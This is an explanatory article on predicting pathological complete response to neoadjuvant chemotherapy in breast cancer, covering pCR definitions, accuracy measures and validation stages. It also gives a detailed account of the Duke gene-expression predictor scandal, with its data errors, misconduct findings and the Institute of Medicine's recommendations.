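# Predicting response to neoadjuvant chemotherapy in breast cancer: validation across hospitals and safety before clinical use

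## Neoadjuvant chemotherapy, complete response and the decisions a prediction could change

Neoadjuvant chemotherapy is chemotherapy given before surgery. In breast cancer it usually shrinks the tumour, and in some patients the pathologist finds no invasive cancer (cancer that has grown beyond the milk ducts or lobules where it began) in the tissue removed at surgery. This result is called a pathological complete response (pCR), and any invasive cancer that remains is called residual disease. Doctors learn the result only after the operation, so researchers have built many models to predict it from routine clinical data, scans, digitised biopsy slides or gene activity in the tumour. Most recent models use machine learning. With reliable predictions, doctors might change the drugs, end chemotherapy early or leave out the operation.

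The chance of pCR depends heavily on the cancer's subtype. Pathologists determine the subtype by testing the biopsy for hormone receptors (HR), through which oestrogen and progesterone drive growth, and for HER2, a growth-signalling protein that several drugs target. Triple-negative cancers lack both oestrogen and progesterone receptors and have no excess of HER2.

### Why the drugs come first, and how treatment runs

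Doctors began giving chemotherapy before surgery in the late 1970s, to women whose tumours were too advanced to remove. Its use has since widened, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes in its guidance to manufacturers, *Pathological Complete Response in Neoadjuvant Treatment of High-Risk Early-Stage Breast Cancer* (2020). Shrinking the tumour before surgery lets some women keep a breast they would otherwise lose. Doctors can also see how the tumour responds, which lets them stop a treatment that isn't working and helps them judge the patient's outlook.

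Longer survival is not an established benefit of giving chemotherapy before surgery rather than after it. Gorzelak-Magiera, Kabut and colleagues (2026) review the trials that compared the two orders in *Pathological Complete Response After Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy in Breast Cancer*. In the American trial NSABP B-18, women who had four cycles of chemotherapy before surgery lived no longer over 16 years than women who had chemotherapy after it. A meta-analysis of 14 randomised trials found fewer mastectomies when chemotherapy came first (relative risk 0.71), with no clear difference in how often the cancer came back locally.

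A course of neoadjuvant chemotherapy takes about five to six months. Before it starts, a radiologist scans the breast and armpit, takes a biopsy and leaves a small metal clip in the tumour, so that the surgeon and pathologist can find the spot if the tumour vanishes. In KEYNOTE-522, the trial that made immunotherapy standard in triple-negative cancer, patients received paclitaxel and carboplatin, then four cycles of an anthracycline (doxorubicin or epirubicin) with cyclophosphamide. Throughout the 24 weeks, they also received the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab every three weeks, for eight doses. One of the newest regimens for HER2-positive cancer, which the FDA approved in May 2026, also has two stages. According to *Trastuzumab Deruxtecan Approved for Early-stage Breast Cancer*, from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), patients receive four cycles of an antibody that carries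 a chemotherapy drug into HER2-bearing cells, then four cycles of a taxane with two other HER2 antibodies. Doctors usually examine or scan the breast during treatment and again at the end. Surgery follows some weeks later, and many patients then have radiotherapy and more drugs.

### What the pathologist looks for

Physical examination and imaging cannot establish pCR. Patients with no palpable tumour commonly still have invasive cancer under the microscope, and the FDA warns trial sponsors against treating this clinical finding as equivalent to pCR. The pathologist has to examine the tissue where the tumour was. For patients who seem to have no cancer left, the FDA's guidance recommends slices 3 to 5 millimetres thick and at least one tissue block for every centimetre of the original tumour, with a minimum of ten blocks. The pathologist stains the sections with hematoxylin and eosin, the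 standard dyes, and slices the lymph nodes every 2 to 3 millimetres. If the first blocks show no cancer, the pathologist should take more.

A pathologist who samples the wrong area can report a pCR that never happened. Yau, Osdoit and colleagues (2021), in *Residual cancer burden after neoadjuvant chemotherapy and long-term survival outcomes*, regard poor sampling as the greatest potential source of this mistake. Reviewing the slides later cannot correct it, because the missed tissue is not on them. Yau and colleagues also note that pCR rates can fall when a hospital adopts a stricter protocol, even if the patients and drugs stay the same.

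Even when the search for remaining cancer is perfect, whether a patient had a complete response depends on the definition used. Three definitions are in common use. Their names come from the staging code for tumours, in which "yp" marks a microscopic finding after treatment, "T" stands for the breast tumour, "N" for the lymph nodes, and "is" for in situ cancer, which is still confined to the ducts. The FDA applied all three to a pooled set of trials with nearly 13,000 patients.

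| Definition | What must be absent | pCR rate in the pooled trials |
|---|---|---|
| ypT0/is | Invasive cancer in the breast | 22% |
| ypT0/is ypN0 | Invasive cancer in the breast and lymph nodes | 18% |
| ypT0 ypN0 | Invasive and in situ cancer in the breast and lymph nodes | 13% |

Cancer left in the lymph nodes raised the risk of recurrence and death, but in situ cancer left in the breast did not affect outlook. The FDA therefore rejects the breast-only definition and accepts either of the other two.

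The choice of definition affects prediction models because developers train them on each patient's data paired with a label, pCR or residual disease, taken from the pathology report. Five patients in every 100 change label between the second and third definitions, which is more than a quarter of the patients the second definition counts as pCR. Muntean (2026), in *From cN2 to ypN0*, reports on 560 patients at a Romanian cancer centre who all had extensive lymph-node disease before treatment. The breast was clear in 175 of them, but both breast and nodes were clear in only 151, so 24 patients would be labelled pCR under a breast-only rule and residual disease under the joint one.

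Hospitals do differ in whether they count remaining in situ cancer as a failure to reach pCR. *Analysis of computational tumor-infiltrating lymphocytes in breast cancer* describes TIGER, a competition for AI systems that read breast tissue slides. In two of its patient groups, remaining in situ cancer counted as a failure. In two others it was ignored because no information on it was available. A model that had learned the first rule perfectly would appear to make errors in the second pair of groups, so differing rules can explain part of a drop in measured accuracy between hospitals.

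### Residual cancer burden

A yes-or-no label also puts a patient with a few surviving cancer cells in the same class as a patient whose tumour hardly responded. The residual cancer burden (RCB) score, which pathologists have used since 2007, measures how much cancer is left. The consensus review *Definition of High-Risk Early Hormone-Positive HER2−Negative Breast Cancer* lists its components as the two dimensions of the tumour bed, the share of the bed that cancer cells occupy, the share of that cancer that is in situ, the number of affected nodes and the size of the largest deposit in a node. A score of zero is pCR. Scores above zero and up to 1.36 are class 1, those above 1.36 and up to 3.28 are class 2, and higher scores are class 3.

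Yau and colleagues pooled 5,161 patients from 12 hospitals and trials in Europe and the United States. Five years after the start of treatment, 91% of those with pCR were alive without recurrence, against 86% in class 1, 74% in class 2 and 58% in class 3. The pattern held in every subtype, except that in HR-positive, HER2-negative cancer, patients in class 1 did as well as those with pCR (hazard ratio 0.97, where 1 means equal risk). A model that mistakes a class 1 tumour for a pCR may therefore do the patient little harm in this subtype, but the same error is more serious in triple-negative cancer, where outcomes in the two groups did differ.

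### How often it happens

The table compares the pooled patients of Yau and colleagues, treated between 1994 and 2019, with a large group from routine care. The routine-care group comes from *Pathological complete response and long-term outcomes after neoadjuvant therapy for breast cancer* (Fu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) and includes 3,803 patients treated between 2012 and 2021, drawn from a database covering 42 Chinese centres. In both studies, complete response meant no invasive cancer in the breast and no cancer in the nodes, whether or not in situ cancer remained.

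| Subtype | Yau and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| HR-negative, HER2-positive | 66% | 44% |
| Triple-negative | 43% | 26% |
| HR-positive, HER2-positive | 36% | 30% |
| HR-positive, HER2-negative | 11% | 9% |

(The Chinese database splits HER2-positive cancers by the oestrogen receptor alone, and the last figure combines its two HER2-negative hormonal groups.)

The subtypes rank in nearly the same order in the two columns, but the rates differ widely, probably in part because of the drugs used. Only about a fifth of the Chinese patients received platinum chemotherapy, and some with HER2-positive cancer received no HER2 drug before surgery. Rates are higher where patients get the newer combinations. In the first analysis of KEYNOTE-522, 64.8% of patients reached pCR with pembrolizumab and 51.2% without it. AACR reports pCR rates of 67.3% with the new regimen and 56.3% with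 the older one in the trial behind the 2026 HER2 approval.

pCR rates also change over time within a single country. Among 73,627 US patients with HER2-positive cancer in *Racial and ethnic disparities in neoadjuvant chemotherapy patterns and outcomes*, 21% reached pCR in 2010 and 47.6% in 2022. A model trained on the 2010 patients would predict far too few complete responses in 2022, even if it ranked the 2022 patients well by likelihood of response.

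### What pCR says about survival

For an individual patient, pCR is a good sign. Among the Chinese patients, those with pCR had about a third of the risk of recurrence or death of those without it (adjusted hazard ratio 0.37), and the five-year figures by RCB class follow the same pattern. However, trials have given surprisingly little support for the idea that a treatment that produces more complete responses must also save more lives.

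Statisticians test whether pCR can stand in for survival by comparing trials. For each trial they take the new treatment's effect on pCR and its effect on survival. They then calculate R², the share of the variation in the survival effects that the pCR effects can account for, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (all). *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that the FDA's pooled analysis gave an R² of 0.03 for survival without recurrence. A meta-analysis of 54 trials and 32,611 patients, *Evaluation of pathological complete response as surrogate endpoint* (2021), gave 0.08 for overall survival, however the trials defined pCR. Conforti and Loibl (2025), in *Surrogate End Points for Overall Survival in Neoadjuvant Randomized Clinical Trials*, used individual patient records from 11 trials and found 0.07, with a wide uncertainty range (0.00 to 0.48).

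One of several ways to reconcile the two findings is that the trials may have raised the pCR rate too little to produce a detectable improvement in outcome. In GeparDouze, a trial of the immunotherapy drug atezolizumab in triple-negative cancer, the pCR rate rose from 57% to 63%. Even if pCR itself caused the whole 17-point gap in five-year outcome between RCB class 0 and class 2, six extra complete responses per 100 patients would improve the average by only about one point, which few trials are large enough to detect. The FDA similarly notes that only one of the trials it pooled had raised the pCR rate by more than ten points. If this explanation is right, a large enough effect on pCR could still be good evidence that a drug improves long-term outcomes. The agency does accept a large gain as grounds for provisional approval, provided that a trial with survival outcomes is under way.

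The other explanation is that pCR partly marks cancers that would have done well anyway, and that drugs can act on stray cells elsewhere in the body without clearing the breast. Some results fit this explanation. Gorzelak-Magiera and colleagues report that in the PARTNER trial, adding olaparib before surgery in patients with inherited BRCA mutations improved survival without changing the pCR rate. In KEYNOTE-522, pembrolizumab reduced recurrences among most patients who did not reach pCR, according to *Event-free survival by residual cancer burden with pembrolizumab in early-stage TNBC* (2024). Both explanations probably hold to some degree. A model can therefore predict pCR, and so a patient's outlook, correctly while a treatment rule built on it fails to help anyone live longer. Only a comparison of patients treated with and without the rule can show whether it improves survival.

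### Four decisions, and the cost of error

Wrong predictions matter more now because the finding at surgery determines which drugs come next. The KATHERINE trial changed treatment for patients with HER2-positive cancer and residual disease. After three years, 88% of those who switched to trastuzumab emtansine were free of invasive disease, against 77% of those who stayed on trastuzumab. Trastuzumab deruxtecan has since outperformed trastuzumab emtansine, with AACR reporting 92.4% against 83.7%, and the FDA's May 2026 approval includes this use. In triple-negative cancer with residual disease, the chemotherapy pill capecitabine raised five-year survival from 70.3% to 78.8% in the CREATE-X trial. For patients with inherited BRCA mutations, residual disease is one of the main reasons to give a year of olaparib.

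In what follows, a "yes" is a prediction of pCR and a "no" a prediction of residual disease.

*Whether to treat before surgery.* After a wrong "yes", a patient spends five months with the tumour still in the breast and then needs the larger operation anyway. Occasionally the cancer grows so much that surgeons can no longer remove it. Otherwise the harm is modest, since chemotherapy works about as well before surgery as after it. A wrong "no" may lead a woman to lose a breast that she could have kept. Even a correct "no" is a poor reason to operate first in HER2-positive or triple-negative cancer, because the patients who gained from the switch in KATHERINE were those who still had cancer after treatment before surgery. If a patient has surgery first, her doctors can't find out whether the drugs would have left cancer behind.

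A prediction of pathological complete response (pCR) could change which drugs a doctor gives. If the model predicts pCR, the doctor might choose a lighter regimen, and if that prediction is wrong, cancer may survive that stronger drugs would have cleared. If the model wrongly predicts no pCR, the patient may be given stronger drugs and suffer unnecessary toxicity. In the trial of trastuzumab deruxtecan after surgery, 9.6% of patients given the drug developed lung inflammation, compared with 1.6% in the comparison group, and two patients died of it. Even an accurate model may not help a doctor choose between two regimens, because that choice requires the patient's chance of pCR on each. A model trained only on patients who received one regimen can identify those likely to respond to it, but it cannot predict whether the other would have worked better.

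A prediction made midway through chemotherapy could help doctors decide whether to stop or switch drugs. The model can use changes on scans after some weeks of treatment, which ought to make prediction easier. If it wrongly predicts a complete response, doctors may stop chemotherapy while living cancer remains that the omitted cycles might have killed. If it wrongly predicts that cancer will remain, patients may get more cycles than necessary or be switched away from drugs that were working. In the PHERGain trial, doctors gave one group of patients with HER2-positive cancer two HER2 antibodies without chemotherapy and added chemotherapy only if a PET scan showed no response. Three years after surgery, 94% of that group were free of invasive recurrence. All the patients were still due to have surgery, which would show whether a scan had been misleading.

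If a model's prediction is used to omit surgery, there is no surgical specimen to check it against. If the model wrongly predicts a pathological complete response (pCR), invasive cancer stays in the breast undetected, and the patient also misses the drugs for residual disease. If it wrongly predicts residual disease, the patient has an operation that removes no invasive cancer, as every patient with pCR does today. Because the first error is much more harmful, a model needs to be much more certain to replace surgery than to prompt an extra scan.

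### Measuring a model's accuracy

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 40 have pCR at surgery. Before surgery, a model gave each patient a probability of pCR, and doctors counted any probability above a chosen cutoff as a "yes".

| | pCR at surgery | Residual disease at surgery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts pCR | 32 | 12 | 44 |
| Model predicts residual disease | 8 | 48 | 56 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

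Sensitivity is the share of patients with pCR whom the model correctly identifies, 32 of 40, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients with residual disease whom it correctly identifies, 48 of 60, also 80%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of patients predicted to have pCR who do have it, 32 of 44, or 73%. PPV is the most relevant of the three for a patient considering whether to forgo surgery. If all 44 did so, 12 would be left with invasive cancer.

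PPV depends on how common pCR is. Among 100 patients with HR-positive, HER2-negative cancer, about 10 will have pCR. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the same model would correctly predict pCR in 8 of them and wrongly predict it in 18 of the other 90. Only 8 of its 26 positive predictions would be correct, so the PPV would fall to 31%.

A stricter cutoff would reduce the 12 false positives and increase the 8 missed responses. To judge a model without choosing a cutoff, researchers report the AUC, the area under the curve of sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every cutoff. It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with pCR a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The 40 and 60 patients above form 2,400 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.80 means that the model ranks 1,920 of them correctly. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance,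 and an AUC of 1 means that the model ranks every pair correctly.

Results within each subtype are a fairer test of a model than an AUC across mixed subtypes, which can make the model look better than it is. For the patients of Yau and colleagues, ranking them only by the pCR rates of the four subtypes would give an AUC of about 0.73. A system that reads scans or slides and reaches 0.75 in a similar mixture may therefore add very little to the first biopsy report.

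The AUC also doesn't measure calibration, which is whether a model's probabilities are right. In a well-calibrated model, about 70 of every 100 patients given a 70% chance of pCR should achieve it. Halving all of that model's probabilities would leave its AUC unchanged but make its predictions badly wrong. Calibration is usually the first thing to worsen when drugs improve or a model moves to a hospital with different patients, and developers can often restore it by adjusting the model to local pCR rates.

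### From internal to prospective validation

All these measures mean little when they are calculated on the patients used to train the model, because a flexible model can score well by fitting accidents of its training data, such as the marks of one scanner. Developers therefore begin with internal validation, in which they hold back some patients from the same hospitals, or repeatedly train on most of the data and test on the rest (cross-validation). This shows whether a model has memorised its training cases, but not whether it depends on local practices, because the test patients come from the same hospitals.

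External validation uses patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. The model must be locked first, with its code, inputs and cutoffs fixed, because choosing a cutoff after looking at the new patients turns part of the test into training. The new hospitals may differ in equipment, patients, drugs or definition of pCR (known as dataset shift), and one external hospital samples only one combination of these differences. Small tests also give imprecise estimates. If the 100 patients above were the whole test, the 80% sensitivity would be estimated from 40 people, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%.

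Most external tests are still retrospective, meaning that the researchers already have the outcomes and can leave out, knowingly or not, patients with poor scans or missing data. In prospective validation, they enrol patients as they arrive and record each prediction before surgery, while doctors treat everyone as usual. This shows how the model performs in ordinary use, including how often it returns no prediction, but not what happens when doctors act on its predictions. To find that out, researchers have to let the prediction change treatment, ideally in a randomised trial against usual care, and follow the patients long enough to count recurrences and deaths.

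## The Duke gene-expression predictors, which reached patients before they were checked

In April 2008, Duke University in North Carolina opened a randomised trial that used a computed prediction to choose the chemotherapy some women received before breast surgery. Such a trial is normally the last step in testing a predictor, but Duke began this one five months after statisticians had reported in print that they couldn't reproduce the results behind the predictions. The trial closed early, the researchers retracted their papers, and in 2015 a US government office found that one of them had committed research misconduct.

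### From cell lines to a probability

Joseph Nevins and Anil Potti, who developed the predictors, studied gene expression, the activity of each gene in a tissue sample. A microarray, a chip with probes for thousands of genes, can measure it in one biopsy. In *Genomic signatures to guide the use of chemotherapeutics* (*Nature Medicine*, 2006), they and their colleagues reported that gene expression in laboratory-grown cancer cells could predict which of seven chemotherapy drugs would work in a patient. Four of the seven (doxorubicin, docetaxel, paclitaxel and cyclophosphamide) are standard treatments for breast cancer.

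The Duke group started from the NCI-60, a panel of 60 cancer cell lines on which the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) tests chemotherapy drugs. Technicians expose each line to a range of doses and estimate the dose that halves its growth. *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) describes how the group then built a predictor for each drug. They picked the most sensitive and the most resistant lines, 22 for doxorubicin, and then the genes whose activity differed most between the two sets. These genes are called a signature. Software condensed their activity into a single score and converted the score into a probability that a sample was sensitive to the drug. To use the signature on a patient, a laboratory measures the same genes in her biopsy and runs the same calculation.

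The approach was attractive because it needed no patients for training. Developers would otherwise have to find hundreds of people who had taken a drug and whose outcomes were known. The NCI publishes its measurements for every chemotherapy drug in use, so the same steps could in principle produce a predictor for any of them. Other researchers had cited the paper 212 times by August 2009.

Breast cancer patients usually receive several drugs, so the Duke group also had to combine its single-drug predictions. The apparent proof that this worked came from EORTC 10994, a European trial that randomised patients to receive either FEC (fluorouracil, epirubicin and cyclophosphamide) or TET (docetaxel, then epirubicin with docetaxel) before surgery. In *Validation of gene signatures that predict the response of breast cancer* (*Lancet Oncology*, 2007), Bonnefoi and colleagues, including Potti and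 Nevins, applied the signatures to oestrogen-receptor-negative tumours from the trial. They suggested that choosing each patient's regimen by signature might have raised the response rate from 44% to 70%. That gain, from existing drugs alone, would have been almost twice what pembrolizumab later added in KEYNOTE-522.

### What the statisticians found

Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes worked at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, where colleagues wanted to use the method. They wrote to the Duke group from November 2006 to June 2007 but still could not repeat the work from the published description. So they worked backwards from the published gene lists, plots and data files, searching for the inputs that would produce them.

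**Shifted gene lists.** Duke had also published a signature for cisplatin, a drug that damages DNA. When Baggerly and Coombes plotted its 45 reported genes, the sensitive and resistant cell lines looked alike. When they replaced each gene with the one in the next row of the data table, the lines separated cleanly, and Duke's own software then reproduced the published plot exactly. The published list was off by one row. The error may not have changed any patient's score, because the software may still have read the right rows, and the Duke group called most such errors clerical. But anyone who built the test from the published list would have measured the wrong genes.

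The shift accounted for 41 of the 45 entries. The other four included probes for ERCC1 and ERCC4, genes involved in DNA repair. The Duke researchers had pointed to these genes as a sign that the signature made biological sense, since cells that repair DNA well can resist cisplatin. The software never selected any of the four probes, and two of them were not on the chip that had produced the data.

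**Reversed labels.** Duke had tested the doxorubicin signature on 122 leukaemia samples and listed 23 as sensitive and 99 as resistant. The study that supplied the samples had 94 sensitive and 28 resistant to daunorubicin, a closely related drug. The training data also had reversed labels. The group labelled "sensitive" included the cell line NCI/ADR-RES, short for "adriamycin resistant", and adriamycin is another name for doxorubicin. Baggerly and Coombes found at least one reversal for every drug for which they had more than one source.

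A signature trained on reversed labels recommends a drug to the patients least likely to benefit. Reversal turns an AUC of 0.8 into 0.2, so a proper test on correctly labelled patients should reveal the error. Two Duke papers, from 2006 and 2008, both reported better-than-chance predictions in patients for paclitaxel and doxorubicin, but the positions of the sensitive and resistant cell lines were swapped between their plots for these drugs. If the plots matched the models, at least one of those results had to be wrong.

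Only 84 of the 122 leukaemia samples were distinct. One sample appeared four times, labelled sensitive once and resistant three times, so no model could classify all four entries correctly. The Duke group published a correction in 2008 and replaced the file with a list of 95 samples. Only 80 of those were distinct, and six of the 80 were labelled both sensitive and resistant.

The best single result in the breast cancer validation was a reported AUC of 0.943 for cyclophosphamide in patients who received FEC. Baggerly and Coombes obtained the individual scores and got the same AUC from them. But when they tried to compute the scores from the gene measurements, their closest approximation gave 0.348, worse than chance. They couldn't be sure they had followed every step, so 0.348 is a poor estimate of the signature's true accuracy. It is better evidence that the published method did not produce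 the published scores. The signature was also doubtful on pharmacological grounds, because the body must convert cyclophosphamide to its active form before it works. The drug therefore does nothing to cells in a dish, and the NCI-60 lines showed no real difference in sensitivity to it.

Baggerly and Coombes also inferred that the researchers had combined the single-drug predictions in three different ways. For TET, they took the higher of the two drugs' probabilities. For FEC, they added the three probabilities, multiplied by five eighths and subtracted a quarter. If each drug's predicted probability were 50%, a patient would score 50% for TET and 69% for FEC, a difference unrelated to her tumour. For the paclitaxel-based regimen in the 2006 paper, they added four probabilities and subtracted their product. This put every patient's total above 100%, and the researchers then rescaled the totals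 to fit between 0 and 100%. The laboratory had also run all the TET samples on a different scanner, and at a different time, from the FEC samples, so any difference in gene activity between the two groups could have come from the equipment.

Even without the errors, the signatures Baggerly and Coombes built from the NCI-60 predicted patients' responses no better than chance. Coombes, Wang and Baggerly got the same result in a more systematic attempt that drew cell lines at random for comparison (*Genomic signatures based on the NCI60 cell lines do not predict*).

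The statisticians struggled to publish these findings in medical journals. *Nature Medicine* printed their first letter in November 2007 beside a reply in which Potti and Nevins called their approach "reproducible and robust". Over the following year, *Nature Medicine*, *Lancet Oncology* and the *Journal of Clinical Oncology* each rejected a letter from the statisticians. Their full analysis appeared in a statistics journal in September 2009, when all three of Duke's trials were under way.

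### The trials

The three trials recruited 127 of an intended 467 patients, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), a report that the NCI requested after the affair.

| Trial | Drugs the predictors chose between | Opened | Planned | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced lung cancer | Cisplatin or pemetrexed, each with gemcitabine | June 2007 | 80 | 47 |
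| Early lung cancer, after surgery | Vinorelbine or pemetrexed, each with cisplatin | October 2007 | 117 | 24 |
| Early breast cancer, before surgery | Doxorubicin or docetaxel, each with cyclophosphamide | April 2008 | 270 | 56 |

The breast trial enrolled women with HER2-negative tumours larger than 1.5 cm. The registry entry, reproduced in trials.co's *Trial to Evaluate Genomic Expression Profiles to Direct Preoperative Chemotherapy*, describes a guided and an unguided arm. In the guided arm, a woman whose predicted chance of responding to one regimen was above 60% received that regimen. If neither reached 60%, the researchers assigned one at random. In the unguided arm, they assigned all regimens at random. All the women had four cycles and then surgery, and the researchers planned to compare the arms' pCR rates.

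This was a reasonable design for a final test of a predictor, because the guided arm should have had more complete responses if the signatures worked. But the researchers had not settled the test, since a secondary aim was to find out whether 60% was the best cutoff. They also counted a pCR even when cancer remained in the lymph nodes, a definition that the FDA rejects. With 56 patients, the trial could show only a very large difference between the arms.

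The lung trials had even less evidence behind them. Duke began enrolling patients with advanced lung cancer four months before the cisplatin signature was published in a journal, and the researchers had tested that signature on ovarian cancer cells and tumours but never on lung tumours. For pemetrexed they had only cell-line results. Potti wrote in a March 2008 grant application that it was "probably a little bit premature" to sort patients by the pemetrexed test, but the trial in early lung cancer had been using that test since October 2007.

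Duke's reviewers approved the trials for several reasons. The committee that judged the trials' scientific merit apparently relied on the journals' decision to publish. Duke's genomics institute ran the trials outside the cancer centre's usual supervision. The ethics board believed that the FDA did not regard computational models as medical devices. It also thought the risk was small because the tests only chose between standard treatments. That argument has some force, since a wrongly assigned patient still received a recognised regimen, but a predictor with reversed labels would steer her towards the worse drug, whereas random assignment would give her an even chance of the better one.

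### Suspension, restart and closure

In 2009 the NCI reviewed a proposal for a larger lung cancer trial that would have used six of the Duke tests. NCI reviewers noticed that the proposal described the tests differently from the published papers, and they learned that Duke was already using some of the tests in trials to choose patients' treatment. The NCI contacted Duke in September, the month the Baggerly and Coombes paper appeared, and Duke suspended the trials in October.

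Nevins defended the approach by citing the European breast cancer study. He said it had been a blinded validation, meaning that whoever calculated the predictions did not know how the patients had fared. Within weeks, some of his co-authors on that study told a reporter that it had not been blinded.

Duke's ethics board asked two outside statisticians whether the researchers had answered the criticisms and whether the methods remained valid. During the review, Baggerly examined newly posted Duke data and found that all the validation samples for the cisplatin and pemetrexed tests were mislabeled. He sent a report to Duke. Nevins asked the university to keep it from the reviewers, and Duke's leaders agreed, fearing that it might bias the review. In December the reviewers concluded that the Duke approaches were "viable and likely to succeed", although they had found no description of the methods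 detailed enough to replicate the results. They also wrote, incorrectly, that none of the trials used the pemetrexed signature. Duke restarted all three trials early in 2010.

The NCI then discovered that it was partly funding the advanced lung cancer trial and demanded the data and code behind the cisplatin test. Its statistician Lisa McShane could not reproduce the published results. In July, a newsletter reported that Potti had misstated his credentials, more than 30 statisticians wrote to the NCI's director, and Duke suspended the trials again. William Barry, a Duke statistician, compared the cisplatin validation data with the original laboratory records and found that they did not match. With the correct values, the predictions were no longer associated with drug sensitivity. Duke closed the breast trial and the advanced lung cancer trial in November 2010 and the remaining trial in February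 2011.

The Duke researchers found the same kind of corruption in other validation data. One set came from 133 women treated at MD Anderson before breast surgery, 34 of whom had responded. Duke's copy also had 34 responders, but it gave the wrong outcome for 24 women, 12 in each direction, so checking the totals would not have revealed the errors. Changing so few labels can make a useless predictor look good. Suppose a signature ranks the women at random, for an AUC of 0.5. If someone relabels the 12 lowest-scoring responders as non-responders and the 12 highest-scoring non-responders as responders, the AUC rises to about 0.86.

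The *Nature Medicine* paper was retracted in January 2011 because its authors had been "unable to reproduce certain crucial experiments" (Duke Chronicle, *Withdrawal of 2006 paper marks second retraction*, 2011). Bonnefoi, Potti and colleagues withdrew the *Lancet Oncology* paper the following month (*Retraction--Validation of gene signatures that predict the response of breast cancer*, 2011). Duke Chronicle's *Journal retracts paper based on withdrawn work* (2011) reported that some of the data used to validate the original signatures had wrong response labels, and that two of the signatures did not predict response once the labels were corrected.

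In November 2015, the Office of Research Integrity concluded in *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) that Potti had altered data to make predictors look more accurate. The alterations included the 24 reversed outcomes, 46 of 89 recurrence labels used to validate a lung cancer predictor, and values in the cisplatin data that went to the NCI in 2010. The office also found that he had reported false data in nine published papers, including the two on breast cancer signatures, by disregarding accepted scientific methods. In a grant application, he had claimed that 6 of 33 patients responded to a drug when only four had enrolled and none had responded. Potti settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to supervision of any federally funded research for five years. The Cancer Letter objected in *ORI’s Deal with Potti Doesn’t Address The Role Duke Deans Played* (2015) that the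 settlement left out how much the university's deans had known. Duke and Potti also settled a malpractice lawsuit, according to Retraction Watch's *It’s official*.

The finding does not show that every error was deliberate. A list shifted by one row looks like a spreadsheet accident, and in 2009 Baggerly and Coombes described only simple mistakes hidden by poor documentation. As outsiders, they could not have distinguished an accident from a deliberate change. The effect on patients in the trials would have been the same in either case.

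### What the Institute of Medicine recommended

The Institute of Medicine drew a "bright line" between developing a test and using it to direct treatment in a trial, and said researchers should meet several conditions before crossing it.

- They should lock the model and put every computational step in writing. Any later change sends the test back to validation.
- They should deposit the data in an independently managed database and make the code available, so that others can rerun the analysis.
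- They should confirm the locked model on independent samples, if possible without access to the outcomes until they have made the predictions. A certified clinical laboratory should then validate the complete test.
- They should discuss the test and its intended use with the FDA before validation begins. If the test will influence patients' treatment in a trial, the law requires them to consult the agency.

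The Institute of Medicine also asked universities to give statisticians equal standing as investigators and to name an official to handle serious criticism. It asked journals to set clear procedures for reporting errors. It believed that following its recommendations would have prevented the problems at Duke. The main safeguards would have worked against the individual errors as follows.

| Error | Safeguard most likely to catch it |
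|---|---|
| Gene list shifted by one row | Open data and code, because a rerun would give a different list |
| Sensitive and resistant labels reversed | Open data with named samples; independent validation, where the AUC would fall below 0.5 |
| Duplicated and contradictory samples | Open data with sample identifiers |
| Three combination rules, shifting cutoffs | A locked model |
| Regimens run on different scanners | Open raw files, which record dates and equipment |
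| Altered patient outcomes | Independent validation, with the outcomes in someone else's hands |
| No test on lung tumours | Independent validation in the intended patients; FDA consultation |

Locking a predictor before testing it ensures that the result applies to one fixed version. The Duke researchers used different cutoffs for breast and ovarian tumours and different rules for different drug combinations, so no single predictor had passed any test. With that much freedom, a team can find a version that fits almost any set of patients, even unintentionally. Locking would not have corrected the wrong labels, however, and a locked model with reversed labels would be consistently wrong.

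Open data and code would probably have helped most with the simple mistakes. Baggerly and Coombes found them after months of reconstruction from only part of the material, and complete scripts could have shortened that work a great deal. Openness helps much less against falsified data, because an outsider who reruns sound code on an altered file will get the reported result. Duke's outside reviewers had only the data the researchers gave them. Barry discovered the alterations by going back to the original records, so it matters who holds the outcome data.

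In 2009 the FDA told the Duke researchers that the tests needed an investigational device exemption, the permission required before an unapproved device can be used in some trials. Potti wrote a reply, but the FDA has no record of receiving it, and the ethics board took the agency's silence to mean that no exemption was needed. The Institute of Medicine thinks an FDA review at the outset would probably have exposed some of the validation problems, since the agency would likely have asked for validation data and a locked procedure. That seems right for the lung trials, because Duke had no results from lung tumours to submit. It seems less certain for breast cancer, because Duke had favourable results on paper, and a reviewer who did not check them against the source records might have accepted them.

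*Evaluation of a 30 gene paclitaxel fluorouracil doxorubicin* describes a more orderly test of another gene-expression predictor of response in breast cancer, carried out prospectively in an international randomised trial. The 30-gene predictor had an AUC of 0.711 in patients who received paclitaxel with fluorouracil, doxorubicin and cyclophosphamide. In those who received the same drugs without paclitaxel, its AUC was 0.584 and its PPV was only 9%. Even in the paclitaxel group, it performed only about as well as a nomogram, a simple scoring chart, based on routine clinical variables.

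## Prediction from routine clinical and pathology data

The routine variables that matched the 30-gene predictor are in every patient's file before treatment starts: age, the size and spread of the tumour, and the pathologist's report on the biopsy. A simple equation can turn them into a probability of pCR at no extra cost. A model that needs scans, slides or gene measurements has to predict pCR better than that equation to be worth using.

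An early equation of this kind is the MD Anderson nomogram, which Rouzier, Pusztai and colleagues (2005) described in *Nomograms to predict pathologic complete response and metastasis-free survival after preoperative chemotherapy*. On this printed chart, a doctor adds up points for the cancer's stage, its oestrogen-receptor status, its grade (how abnormal the cells look, from 1 to 3) and the number of chemotherapy cycles before surgery, then reads off a probability. The researchers built it on 496 anthracycline-treated patients at a French hospital, where its AUC was 0.77. The AUC was similar, at 0.79, in 337 anthracycline-treated patients at MD Anderson in Houston.

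The nomogram did less well in another 237 Houston patients, who had received paclitaxel in addition to the earlier drugs. Among those with a predicted chance of pCR of 38% or more, 85% reached it. Among those with a predicted chance between 14% and 38%, half of the patients given paclitaxel weekly reached pCR, compared with 27% of those given it every three weeks. The nomogram still separated likely from unlikely responders, but its probabilities were wrong for the new treatment.

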